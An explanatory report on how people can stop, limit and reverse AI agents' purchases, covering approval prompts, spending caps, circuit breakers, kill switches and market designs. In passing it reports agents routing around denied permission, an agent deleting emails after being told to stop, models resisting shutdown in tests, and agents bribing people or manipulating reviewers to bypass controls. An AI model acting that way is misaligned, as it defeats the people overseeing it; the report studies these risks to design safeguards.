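If a marketplace's supervisor notices 160 voucher sales in a minute, somebody still has to be able to stop them. People can intervene at several points, which differ in who can act and how quickly:

| Means | Who holds it | How fast it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each purchase | The principal | As fast as a person can read | People stop reading |
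| Standing limit | The principal sets it, and an operator or payment company enforces it | Instantly | It allows every mistake within the limit |
| Automatic pause | The marketplace | Within seconds | Trading can move elsewhere |
| Revocation or shutdown | The issuer of the credential, or the operator | Seconds to hours | Sellers may keep accepting an old credential |
| Reversal | The seller, card issuer or exchange | Minutes to weeks | Some payments can't be recalled |

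### Approval before each purchase

Ana can easily approve a flight, a room and an insurance policy herself, and ChatGPT Wallet asks its users to approve every purchase. Approving each purchase lets her stop a bad one before any money moves. She can also reject a flight for a reason she never thought to mention, such as a landing at 2 a.m.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and whether it is likely to cause problems later.

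*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and computer files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action ran under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. The reports can't show how many other incidents people prevented by rejecting an action.

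Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action itself. Suppose the hotel agent asks Ana to approve a room for 17 to 24 May. The hotel and price look fine, and she can spot the mistake only if the prompt also shows her flight for 10 to 17 May.

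Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route when denied permission. If Ana rejects an $880 return ticket, her agent might buy two one-way tickets for $440 each. The study also warns that people may keep approving requests because of habit, fatigue or deadlines, so an operator shouldn't treat Ana's last twenty approvals as a sign that she no longer wants to be asked.

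In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how reviewer fatigue could make more oversight less safe. A guard program rated the risk of 125 actions by coding agents and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, after which its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through with everything reviewed |
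|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When there were 50 harmless actions and the guard sent 88% of them for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed pattern of fatigue and need testing on people.

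The results of Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, complicate the case for asking users for approval less often. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. A second relied on an AI model to review them. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

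The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that reviewed every action and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. The published counts imply that people with rules blocked about 40% of these actions, and that even people who reviewed every action blocked only about 60%.

The rules did badly mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group.

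People with rules approved unrequested actions more often than those who reviewed everything, even though they saw fewer prompts (an average of 10.9, against 18), so fatigue doesn't easily explain the difference. They may have assumed that their rules had already removed the dangerous actions. But the three designs differed in several ways, so we can't identify the cause from this experiment, and 18 actions are too few to show how people would respond after hundreds of prompts.

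### Limits set in advance

A spending cap doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Suppose a faulty update makes 1,000 agents buy useless data. Together they make 50 purchases a second at $4 each, so they waste $200 a second. Their operator responds as follows:

| Stage | Time | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | 30 seconds | $6,000 |
| Somebody decides to stop the agents | 60 seconds | $12,000 |
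| The agents' access tokens expire | 300 seconds | $60,000 |
| Total | 390 seconds | $78,000 |

Most of the loss comes after the decision to stop. Halving the time the operator takes to decide would save $6,000, while cutting the life of the tokens from five minutes to one would save $48,000.

Now suppose each agent has a total limit of $20. The most they can lose is

1,000 × $20 = $20,000

however slowly anyone responds. The agents reach their limits after 100 seconds, so the cap makes no difference if the operator can stop them sooner than that. It protects against a slow response, which is likely if the fault begins at night.

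The cap has to cover an agent's total spending, including that of its sub-agents. A limit of $20 *per purchase* would stop none of these $4 purchases. A prepaid wallet is the simplest way to enforce a cap, since the agent can't spend more than the wallet holds.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, already requires limits of this kind from stockbrokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), brokers' controls must keep total orders within a limit for each customer and for the broker itself. The controls must also reject apparent errors, such as duplicate orders or orders of an unreasonable size. If an order passes through any electronic system, the checks must be automatic.

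The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer can't raise its own limit during the day. Ana's agent must likewise be unable to raise her limit.

A broker that uses several separate control systems has to coordinate them, but some still don't. In its guidance *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which supervises American brokers, criticises firms for relying on stand-alone controls without considering the total. Ana's five sub-agents with $500 each would create the same problem.

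### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The brokerage firm Knight Capital had a limit in August 2012, but nothing enforced it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened:

1. Knight installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained an old program that the firm had stopped using in 2003.
2. On the morning of 1 August, the system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old program. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened.
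3. When customers' orders arrived, the eighth server activated the old program, which no longer recognised when it had bought or sold enough shares. It kept sending orders.
4. Staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.
5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working. This activated the old program on those servers too.

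In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $170,000 a second. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic $2 million limit on them could have stopped the orders almost at once.

Knight later paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. An operator of shopping agents needs the same guidance. If an engineer has to find out overnight who is allowed to stop 1,000 agents, stopping them will take much longer than 60 seconds.

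### Which purchases a person should approve

Approving every purchase gives Ana the most control over each one, and in Yan's experiment it did better than rules. It also gives her better evidence in a dispute, because she has seen the actual ticket. But it saves her little effort, as Wagman objects.

Whether her agent should ask for approval depends on the purchase. If it buys data 300 times a day at two cents each, it spends $6. At ten seconds per prompt, she would spend 50 minutes a day approving those purchases, while a daily cap would protect the same money without the prompts. A non-refundable $590 ticket is worth two minutes of reading.

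But a cap would allow a bad $590 ticket as well as a good one. Ana therefore needs an overall cap and a rule that the agent must get her approval for purchases that are large, unusual or hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone. That would help her decide which prompts to read carefully.

Yan's results suggest that if an operator gives people a blank list of rules, many will choose "ask" for nearly everything. The operator could instead start with firm defaults, such as blocking purchases from unknown sellers, and let people change them. It would also have to test whether people read the remaining prompts, perhaps by occasionally showing them an obviously wrong purchase that it won't carry out.

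### Automatic pauses

A circuit breaker gives people time to think when prices or sales move unusually fast. American stock markets have one for the whole market and another for individual shares. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, gives these rules:

| Trigger | Pause |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes across the market |
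| The index falls 20% at any time | The rest of the day |
| A share's price reaches the edge of its permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds | Five minutes for that share |

The band for an individual share usually extends 5%, 10% or 20% above and below its average price over the previous five minutes.

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the pauses had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. Prices were less volatile from second to second after trading resumed, but the index still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days.

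The group was made up of exchanges and other self-regulators and took advice from large trading firms, so it was partly judging its members' own rules. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' international trade association, also found that share prices stabilised and selling pressure eased after the pauses.

The prospect of a trading pause can speed up selling, because traders who expect the market to close soon may hurry to sell while they can. This pushes the price towards the limit that triggers the pause, which economists call the "magnet effect". *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which volatility and trading rise sharply as the market approaches the limit, and reports support for the model's predictions in market data. In the model, a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall.

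WFE found no magnet effect in March 2020. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the pauses. But March 2020 is a weak test of the theory, because three of the four pauses began less than six minutes after the market opened, one of them after a single second, so traders had little time to see prices nearing the limit.

China had a worse experience with its new market-wide breaker, which paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It stopped trading on 4 and 7 January 2016, and regulators suspended the breaker after the second day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the pauses failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. Because the limits were so close together, traders who returned after the first pause had good reason to sell quickly. The American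 working group opposed lowering its own first limit to 5%, citing earlier experience with limits that were too low.

The evidence therefore supports pauses triggered by well-spaced limits that ordinary trading rarely reaches. It is not conclusive, because nobody can observe what would have happened on the same day without a pause.

Agents could make the magnet effect stronger. If the voucher market pauses at 99 sales a minute, an agent that sees the count reach 80 has a reason to sell at once, before the pause. The marketplace could weaken this incentive by keeping the exact limit secret or varying it slightly, but that would make it harder for honest sellers to plan.

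A pause also has to reach every place where the same thing trades. In March 2020, staff at CME, the futures exchange, halted trading manually after hearing the pause announced on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts traded. Agents that sell through hundreds of websites could move to one that was still open.

### Revocation and shutdown

European rules require investment firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. Without that information, the firm would have to stop all its algorithms to stop a faulty one.

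Trading venues have a second kill switch in case the firm's own fails. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, as published in the FCA Handbook by Britain's financial regulator, a venue can cancel a firm's unexecuted orders if the firm asks because it can't delete them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. Neither switch reverses completed trades, so a kill switch at Knight would have stopped new losses but left the firm with the shares it had already bought.

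A kill switch for a shopping agent can stop the software, cancel its credentials or freeze its money. The switch must work without the agent's cooperation, because an agent may not stop when told to. Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her emails and carried on when she told it to stop. AI models have also sometimes resisted shutdown in tests.

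A revoked token can keep working for a while, depending on how sellers check it. A seller can quickly verify the signature and expiry time itself, but then it won't learn that the issuer has cancelled the token. This is why the agents in the useless data example kept buying for another 300 seconds after someone decided to stop them. If the seller instead checks every purchase with the issuer, the agents stop as soon as someone makes that decision, and the loss falls from $78,000 to $18,000. But every purchase then takes slightly longer, and nobody can buy anything if the issuer's server fails.

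Short-lived tokens are a compromise that suits small purchases. For expensive ones, sellers could check the token with the issuer each time. Freezing the payment account is often better, because it works even if the seller still accepts revoked tokens, but it fails if the agent can pay from another wallet.

### Stopping agents from many operators

Knight could, in principle, have disconnected its own servers, but Ana's operator cannot shut down the agents that her agent has hired. If the operator stops her agent at 2:00 p.m., the flight agent still has permission to spend $900 and can buy a ticket at 2:05.

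The flight agent's token remains valid because the OAuth token exchange standard doesn't automatically link a new token to the one it came from. Cancelling the first token cancels the second only if the companies have built a way to pass the cancellation on. Otherwise, Ana's operator has to find every agent acting on her authority, perhaps by using an audit trail, and contact each company.

Companies could fix this by applying scope attenuation to time, so that no token expires after the one above it. Suppose every token lasts at most 60 seconds and the agent above has to keep renewing it. Once the operator stops Ana's agent and refuses to renew its token, every agent below it loses its authority within a minute. If a token could expire after the one above it, an agent could renew the next token just before its own expired, and a chain of five tokens might last five minutes. However, with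 such frequent renewal, a brief network failure would also stop agents that were working properly.

If the flight agent has bought Ana's ticket but the hotel agent hasn't booked a room, stopping everything at once could leave her in Lisbon with nowhere to stay. It could also prevent her agent from cancelling a refundable room before the deadline. A better stop would block new purchases but still allow cancellations, refunds and deliveries. An ordinary program should decide which requests to block, since a faulty agent might describe a new purchase as part of an old one.

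Other people may also depend on the agent. If a hotel agent serves 10,000 travellers and cheats ten of them, shutting it down protects future customers but could strand travellers who need it to confirm a room for tonight. The operator can reduce this harm by first slowing the agent or blocking new customers, and by arranging in advance for another company to take over existing bookings. These steps take time, so they suit a hotel agent with a few disputed bookings better than an agent that is stealing $700 every second.

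The Knight case also shows that a hurried repair can spread the damage. Operators should practise shutdowns with their main partners, using play money, to find out whether a revoked token still works at some sellers and whether any sub-agents keep running.

### Reversing a purchase

Once a purchase is complete, someone has to undo it, refund it or compensate the person who lost money. A refund is easiest if the seller agrees. In the United States, airlines generally have to let customers who book directly at least a week before departure hold a fare or cancel a booking without penalty for 24 hours. Ana read her confirmation after two days, by which time this protection would have expired. An operator could help by sending her a clear summary at once and a reminder before the deadline.

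Exchanges can cancel trades, but their rules vary. In March 2020, American options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the market-wide pauses began. CME cancelled none of the contracts that traded while its staff were stopping the market. Two people who traded in the same minute could therefore get different results depending on the market they used.

Reversal gets harder as goods change hands. Suppose A's faulty agent sells a hotel voucher for $80 to a reseller, which sells it to a traveller for $95. If A takes the voucher back, the traveller loses a room although neither the traveller nor the reseller did anything wrong. It would usually be fairer to let the traveller keep the room and make A bear the loss. An early reversal is less likely to cause this problem because there has been less time to resell the voucher.

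Some payments, such as exact x402 payments, can't be recalled. A marketplace can give buyers time to reconsider by holding payments in escrow. In the example of the 1,000 faulty agents, the purchases stopped after six and a half minutes, so with a ten-minute hold every payment would still be in escrow. The operator could then recover the full $78,000 if the escrow rules let it cancel.

Sellers would be reluctant to accept that rule for data, because a buyer could read the data and then cancel the payment. Escrow works better for hotel rooms and other things that the seller delivers later. For data costing a few cents, a low cap is more practical.

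### What law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, those people must be able to override or reverse the system's output and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

This rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The rules will apply to AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2028.

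Ana's agent would probably not count as high-risk even then. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses the stand-alone rules cover. An agent that decides whether Ana gets a loan is therefore much more likely to fall under Article 14 than one that buys her a holiday.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is more directly about agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement from 22 January, describes it as guidance for organisations that deploy them. The framework recommends that these organisations limit agents' autonomy and access to tools from the start, and define significant checkpoints that require human approval, as FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* reports. It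 suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and cases that users specify. This is close to the combination that would suit Ana, but operators aren't legally required to follow the framework.

The ten principles from the May 2026 meeting in Singapore are also voluntary. Under them, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, using controls it can't tamper with, and whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for undoing its effects there when necessary. In Ana's case, that could cover files her agent changed on its operator's servers, but it would not oblige the airline to take back a ticket.

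The securities rules require automatic limits and kill switches, but they don't cover ordinary shopping. A company can therefore run thousands of agents that buy flights and hotel rooms without having to provide either safeguard.

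## Proposed designs for the whole market

Spending caps, identity checks and refund rules protect Ana better if they work together, since a right to a refund is little use when nobody can find the seller. Researchers and companies have proposed three broad ways to combine them, which differ mainly in who takes responsibility for an agent.

| | Existing institutions | Partly insulated markets | Blockchain agents |
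|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for an agent | Its operator or owner | The market, which checks its legal owner | Nobody, apart from past customers |
| What it pays with | Ordinary money | A currency for agents | Digital currency from its own wallet |
| What covers a loss | The seller or its bank | The agent's deposit or an insurance pool | Money in escrow or the agent's deposit |
| Who can stop it | Its operator, a bank or a court | The market | Whoever the wallet's code allows |

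To compare the designs, suppose Ana's hotel agent pays an AI rental agent $700 for a flat during her week in Lisbon. The rental agent sends a confirmation, but the flat doesn't exist.

### Extending existing institutions

The simplest design ties each agent to a legal person and lets it pay by card or bank transfer. It needs no new currency or new kind of court. Card networks have decades of experience handling trade between strangers in different countries, refunding customers and cutting off dishonest sellers, and courts already know how to make a company pay.

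Ana probably discovers the fraud when she arrives in Lisbon. She disputes the charge, and her bank refunds her and reclaims the money from the rental company's bank. If the company has disappeared, its bank usually bears the loss, so banks have a reason to check which sellers they accept. The company's bank can close its account, the operator can shut down the rental agent, and a court can pursue the agent's owner.

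This works well because non-delivery is an old problem. Card rules fit other parts of an agent's purchase less easily. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that a payment initiated by a merchant must follow an earlier one initiated by the customer, but an agent may choose a seller the customer has never used. A payment initiated by the customer requires her active participation, which she can't give if the agent buys while she is asleep. By April 2026, Visa had added rules specifically for agents, while Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents.

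Cards are also too expensive for tiny purchases. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) gives a typical minimum fee of 30 cents plus a percentage. If an agent buys fare data for two cents, the 30 cents alone is 15 times the price of the data.

### Partly insulated markets

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues favor giving agents their own market, with controlled openings to the human economy. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and people would check payments and messages before they affected anything outside the market. The best argument for this design is that the rules would be in place before trading started and would bind every agent in the market. A crash among agents would also do less damage elsewhere.

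A separate currency would strengthen the barrier. Ana could swap $2,000 for 2,000 credits at a supervised exchange, her agents would spend the credits, and sellers would swap them back into dollars. The rental agent and any agent it created would each need an identity linked to a verified legal owner to enter the market. The rental agent would also have to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work.

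After the rental agent takes 700 credits, someone has to decide whether it kept its promise. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an "AI judge", a model that checks the result against the contract and passes or fails it. But if the judge is given only the false confirmation, it may pass the job, and Ana won't discover the fraud until she is in Lisbon. Once an independent overseer confirms the fraud, the agent's bond goes to her or to an insurance pool. The market can cancel the agent's credentials and review its other deals. The exchange could also refuse to convert the 700 credits, unless the agent's owner had already cashed them in weeks before Ana travelled.

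Agents' own currency could also give every user equal buying power, which dollars can't. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user the same allowance, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's goods and leftover money to their own.

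Suppose Ana and another traveller, Ben, each have 100 credits, and a resort has two vacant rooms to share out between them. Ana would pay up to 20 credits extra for the room with a sea view, and Ben would pay up to 40. If the sea view room costs 30 credits and the other costs nothing, Ben takes the view and keeps 70 credits, while Ana takes the other room and keeps all 100. Neither would then swap their room and remaining credits for the other's.

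Equal allowances don't make agents equally good at bidding, and they leave out people who have no agent. Someone could also collect several allowances under false names, so the market might require proof, such as an iris scan, that each account belongs to a different person. The exchange also undermines the allowances, because if Ben can buy another 1,000 credits with dollars, he and Ana no longer have equal spending power. The auction therefore needs a tighter barrier between credits and dollars than ordinary shopping does.

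The market could also charge agents for the trouble they cause. In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates pays a high fee, because the clutter makes everyone else's searches worse. A tiny tax on each message could discourage agents from haggling thousands of times. Safety checks are harder to reward, because they make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope customers will pay extra for certified agents, but acknowledge that the costs and risks of a complex task can be hard to estimate in advance.

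### Agents with their own wallets

Xu wants agents to take part in the economy as peers of humans, with their own identities, money and reputations. An agent can't open a bank account, but it can create a cryptographic key and start trading immediately. Xu argues that people couldn't supervise millions of agents by hand, so the rules have to run automatically. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and release money, could enforce a deal between two agents that can't sue each other.

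Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, describe how such a deal would work:

1. Ana's hotel agent creates a job, sets a deadline and names an evaluator. It then locks $700 in the contract.
2. The rental agent submits a reference to its work, such as a hash of the booking confirmation.
3. The evaluator accepts the work, and the contract pays the rental agent, or rejects it, and the contract refunds the hotel agent.
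4. If the deadline passes without a decision, the hotel agent gets a full refund.

The design works best when the rental agent submits nothing, because the refund then requires no bank, court or deposit. If the agent submits a false confirmation and the evaluator accepts it, the contract pays out and the standard has no step for getting the money back.

The hotel agent could act as evaluator itself and wait until Ana has the keys. But it could also reject the work after she had slept in a good flat. Even an honest evaluator would leave the landlord unpaid if it missed the deadline.

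Ethereum's developers have designed *ERC-8004*, a standard for shared registries where agents can establish an identity, collect reviews and have their work independently checked. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that more than 170,000 agents had registered on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration and a service that responded.

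Their reviews offer little protection. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated fakes. On Base, removing those reviewers' feedback left 87% of rated agents with no valid reviews. The registry also treats each identity as a transferable token, so a cheat could buy one with a good reputation. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) acknowledges that trust is still necessary with blockchain tools.

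### How large a deposit has to be

If customers can't rely on reviews, a deposit gives a dishonest agent something else to lose. For a seller with no reputation to protect, forfeiture deters cheating only if

D × q > G

Here D is the deposit, q is the chance that someone detects the cheating and proves it, and G is the gain. The formula assumes that a cheat keeps the gain even if it loses the deposit. This table gives the deposit needed to protect a $700 payment, and what it would cost an honest seller to tie up that money for three months at 10% a year:

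| Chance of detection and proof | Deposit must exceed | Cost to an honest seller |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $778 | $19 |
| 50% | $1,400 | $35 |
| 10% | $7,000 | $175 |

Deposits therefore go from cheap to very expensive as cheating gets harder to prove. They also have to grow with the number of customers. If one $1,400 deposit covers ten bookings, the rental agent can take $7,000 at once and disappear. Mistaken verdicts add to the cost. If judges wrongly take a $7,000 deposit in one of every 100 honest deals, honest sellers lose another $70 per deal on average.

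*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study sellers that have a reputation. A good reputation attracts more business, which gives the agent more future income to lose but also more money to steal at once. A deposit that grows with the amount of business can offset this temptation, but it makes honest work more expensive and may change how much effort honest agents put in.

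Some deposits already work for computing jobs. In an online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer described a system called AgentChain, in which a worker locks up a deposit and returns a result that anyone can challenge. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, which takes about 11 rounds for a calculation with four billion steps. A program checks that step, and the loser forfeits its deposit. This works because a computer can repeat the step exactly, which it can't do for a real-world event such as Ana arriving at a flat that isn't there.

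### Rules, execution and judgment

When a program can't settle a dispute, somebody has to decide whether an agent loses its deposit. Ruan (2026) argues in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* that agents shouldn't plan a job, carry it out and judge the result themselves, and proposes separating these powers, much as constitutions do for governments.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, work out one version:

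- Agents vote on how to divide the work, along with budgets, deadlines and quality standards. A proposal needs five sponsors, and at least 60% of agents must take part in the vote. A program checks the result against a constitution that people wrote and agents can't change.
- Software carries out the work under those rules. It saves the evidence before anyone evaluates the job, and freezes an agent that behaves unusually.
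- People on an "Override Panel" review the evidence. They can freeze or unfreeze agents, order penalties and amend the constitution. The penalties fall on the agent's human owner.

The design's greatest strength is that anyone can read the smart contract the agents voted for, whereas people can't reliably read an agent's reasoning. If the rental agent sends a false confirmation, the panel can compare the saved evidence with the rules and take the owner's deposit.

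Voting is a weak point because each agent has one vote, so an owner with 100 agents has 100 votes. Requiring a deposit for each agent makes this more expensive but still favours rich owners. The separation of powers is also incomplete, since the panel that judges disputes can change the constitution it applies. With Ruan and Zhang's default settings, the system would collect $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would have to adjust the settings to balance its budget.

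AgentCity's panel of judges has at least five members and preferably seven. Nobody connected to a participating agent can sit on it, and two thirds of the panel can vote to take a corrupt member's deposit. These rules don't remove the need for someone to appoint the judges.

The investors who fund the market could choose the judges, but they would have a reason to favour those who keep trade flowing. Ruan sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation whose members make decisions through a blockchain. If voting power there depended on how many tokens a member held, the largest holders would choose the judges. The NetX Foundation, where both Ruan and Zhang work, has its own token. In *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, Chaffer (2025) would select human reviewers through reputation tokens they stake, which could favour people who have already done well in the market. Under ERC-8183,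 the buyer names the evaluator when it creates the job, although a seller that doesn't trust the choice can refuse the work. Tomašev and colleagues want AI judges to come from independent bodies that undergo strict performance tests.

Appointing judges independently is the best of these options for a large market, provided that the appointing body earns nothing from the trading. It can still fail, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, because powerful people or a group of very capable agents could take over the institutions that run the market and disable its safeguards.

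Ruan and Zhang also try to make bribery unprofitable. Suppose a job is worth $7,000 and each of seven judges deposits $1,000. By their formula, a briber would have to pay at least $5,000, or 71% of the job's value, to compensate five judges for the deposits they risk losing. They call bribery irrational at that cost. But a briber that could steal the whole $7,000 would still gain $2,000, so judges' deposits need to depend on how much a briber could steal.

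### Whether insulation survives when leaving pays

Suppose a landlord pays 5% in fees and taxes inside an insulated market and 1% outside it. Moving a $700 booking outside saves the landlord $28. If the landlord passes half of that on to Ana, each gains $14 as long as nothing goes wrong, so neither has much reason to report the sale.

The market could keep agents from leaving by offering insurance or more customers, and a government could ban trade with unregistered agents. Neither measure would remove what Tomašev and colleagues call the "leakage problem". The connections to the outside economy that make the market useful could also let harm spread beyond it.

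People who check payments at those openings would face the same overload as people who review a monitoring system's alarms. Tomašev and colleagues warn that highly capable agents might also manipulate these reviewers.

Insulation is most likely to last where one gatekeeper controls something agents need, such as a research centre's computers or a hospital's records, and least likely to last for hotel rooms, because anyone can sell one on an ordinary website. Tomašev and colleagues also expect the choice to vary by sector, and suggest that riskier sectors may require tests in a sealed market first.

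### Whether people can override an agent that owns money

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) points out that anyone who can sign with a wallet's private key directly controls its money. An operator can cancel an agent's access token but can't take back a key the agent has copied elsewhere.

The answer therefore depends on the wallet's setup. A programmable wallet can have a daily limit, require a second signature for large payments and let another keyholder recover the money. Ana could safely give an agent $100 in such a wallet because she could take back whatever it hadn't spent.

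The risk is greater if the agent alone controls the wallet and pays for its own servers, as Xu imagines, because its creator couldn't stop it by refusing to pay the bill. People would have to rely on outsiders to stop it, such as the company that rents out the servers. Circle, which issues the USDC stablecoin, can also freeze coins held at a particular address, but nobody can do this for a currency with no issuer.

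Xu worries that an agent with money could pay people to do things that its own safety filters block, or bribe them to bypass security controls. The proposed safeguards include limits on what agents may buy and an emergency pause that designated safety bodies could use. These are sensible, but they compromise the independence Xu wants for agents, because an agent can own money and remain under human control only if somebody else has the power to intervene in its wallet.

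### Whether companies will accept liability

American Express has gone furthest among the big card networks. In April 2026, it announced what it called the industry's first protection for purchases by registered agents. According to the company's *The next generation of commerce*, it will "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The customer must have authorised a registered agent, and the agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions. This could cover Ana's ticket for the wrong week.

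Other companies have promised less. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, from Chargeflow, which sells help with disputed payments, reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does. It also reports that no rule makes the agent's platform liable and that the merchant usually pays if it loses a dispute. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce standards* says the company is working with its partners on the question of whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should pay for a mistake. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, describes the split of liability among merchants, banks and agent platforms as largely unresolved beyond simple fraud.

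American Express can control its risk by deciding which agents to register, and it earns fees from the purchases. Companies in that position may voluntarily accept liability for small, well-documented errors. The people who write an open blockchain standard have neither advantage, so they are very unlikely to compensate Ana. Xu proposes that an agent's creator or operator should bear liability at first, with insurance and deposits gradually taking over. That shift would be premature while fake reviews cost a few cents and nobody can reliably prove most kinds of cheating.

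Legislators may settle some of this, but slowly. According to Chargeflow, Britain's finance ministry closed a consultation on payments by AI agents on 6 October 2026 and had not published a response by 16 November.

### What exists so far

Payments are the most developed part of the first design. Visa runs a programme in which banks test agents' purchases with live cards and real merchants. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that Mastercard and Santander completed a live payment by an AI agent in March 2026, which they described as Europe's first within a regulated bank. In the same article, Chargebacks911, a company that handles payment disputes, warns that the industry has barely addressed how to resolve disputes over such payments. American Express had not finished its specification for registering agents when it described its planned protection.

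Insulated markets exist mainly as experiments, such as the simulated town with its own money. The supervised exchange, equal allowances and independent AI judges are still proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge many of the safeguards they propose need further development.

Blockchain agents already have working wallets, payments and identity registries. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no confirmation that the registry for independent checks of agents' work had launched outside test networks. In an online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one team reported running evaluators on a test network, with no deposit required for now. Chaffer describes the token scheme as "purely theoretical".

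The separation of powers is also untested. Ruan and Zhang have designed an experiment with up to 1,000 agents, some deliberately hostile, to find out whether the rules help agents cooperate. The experiment will simulate the human judges, so it won't show whether real judges would be competent, honest or hard to bribe.
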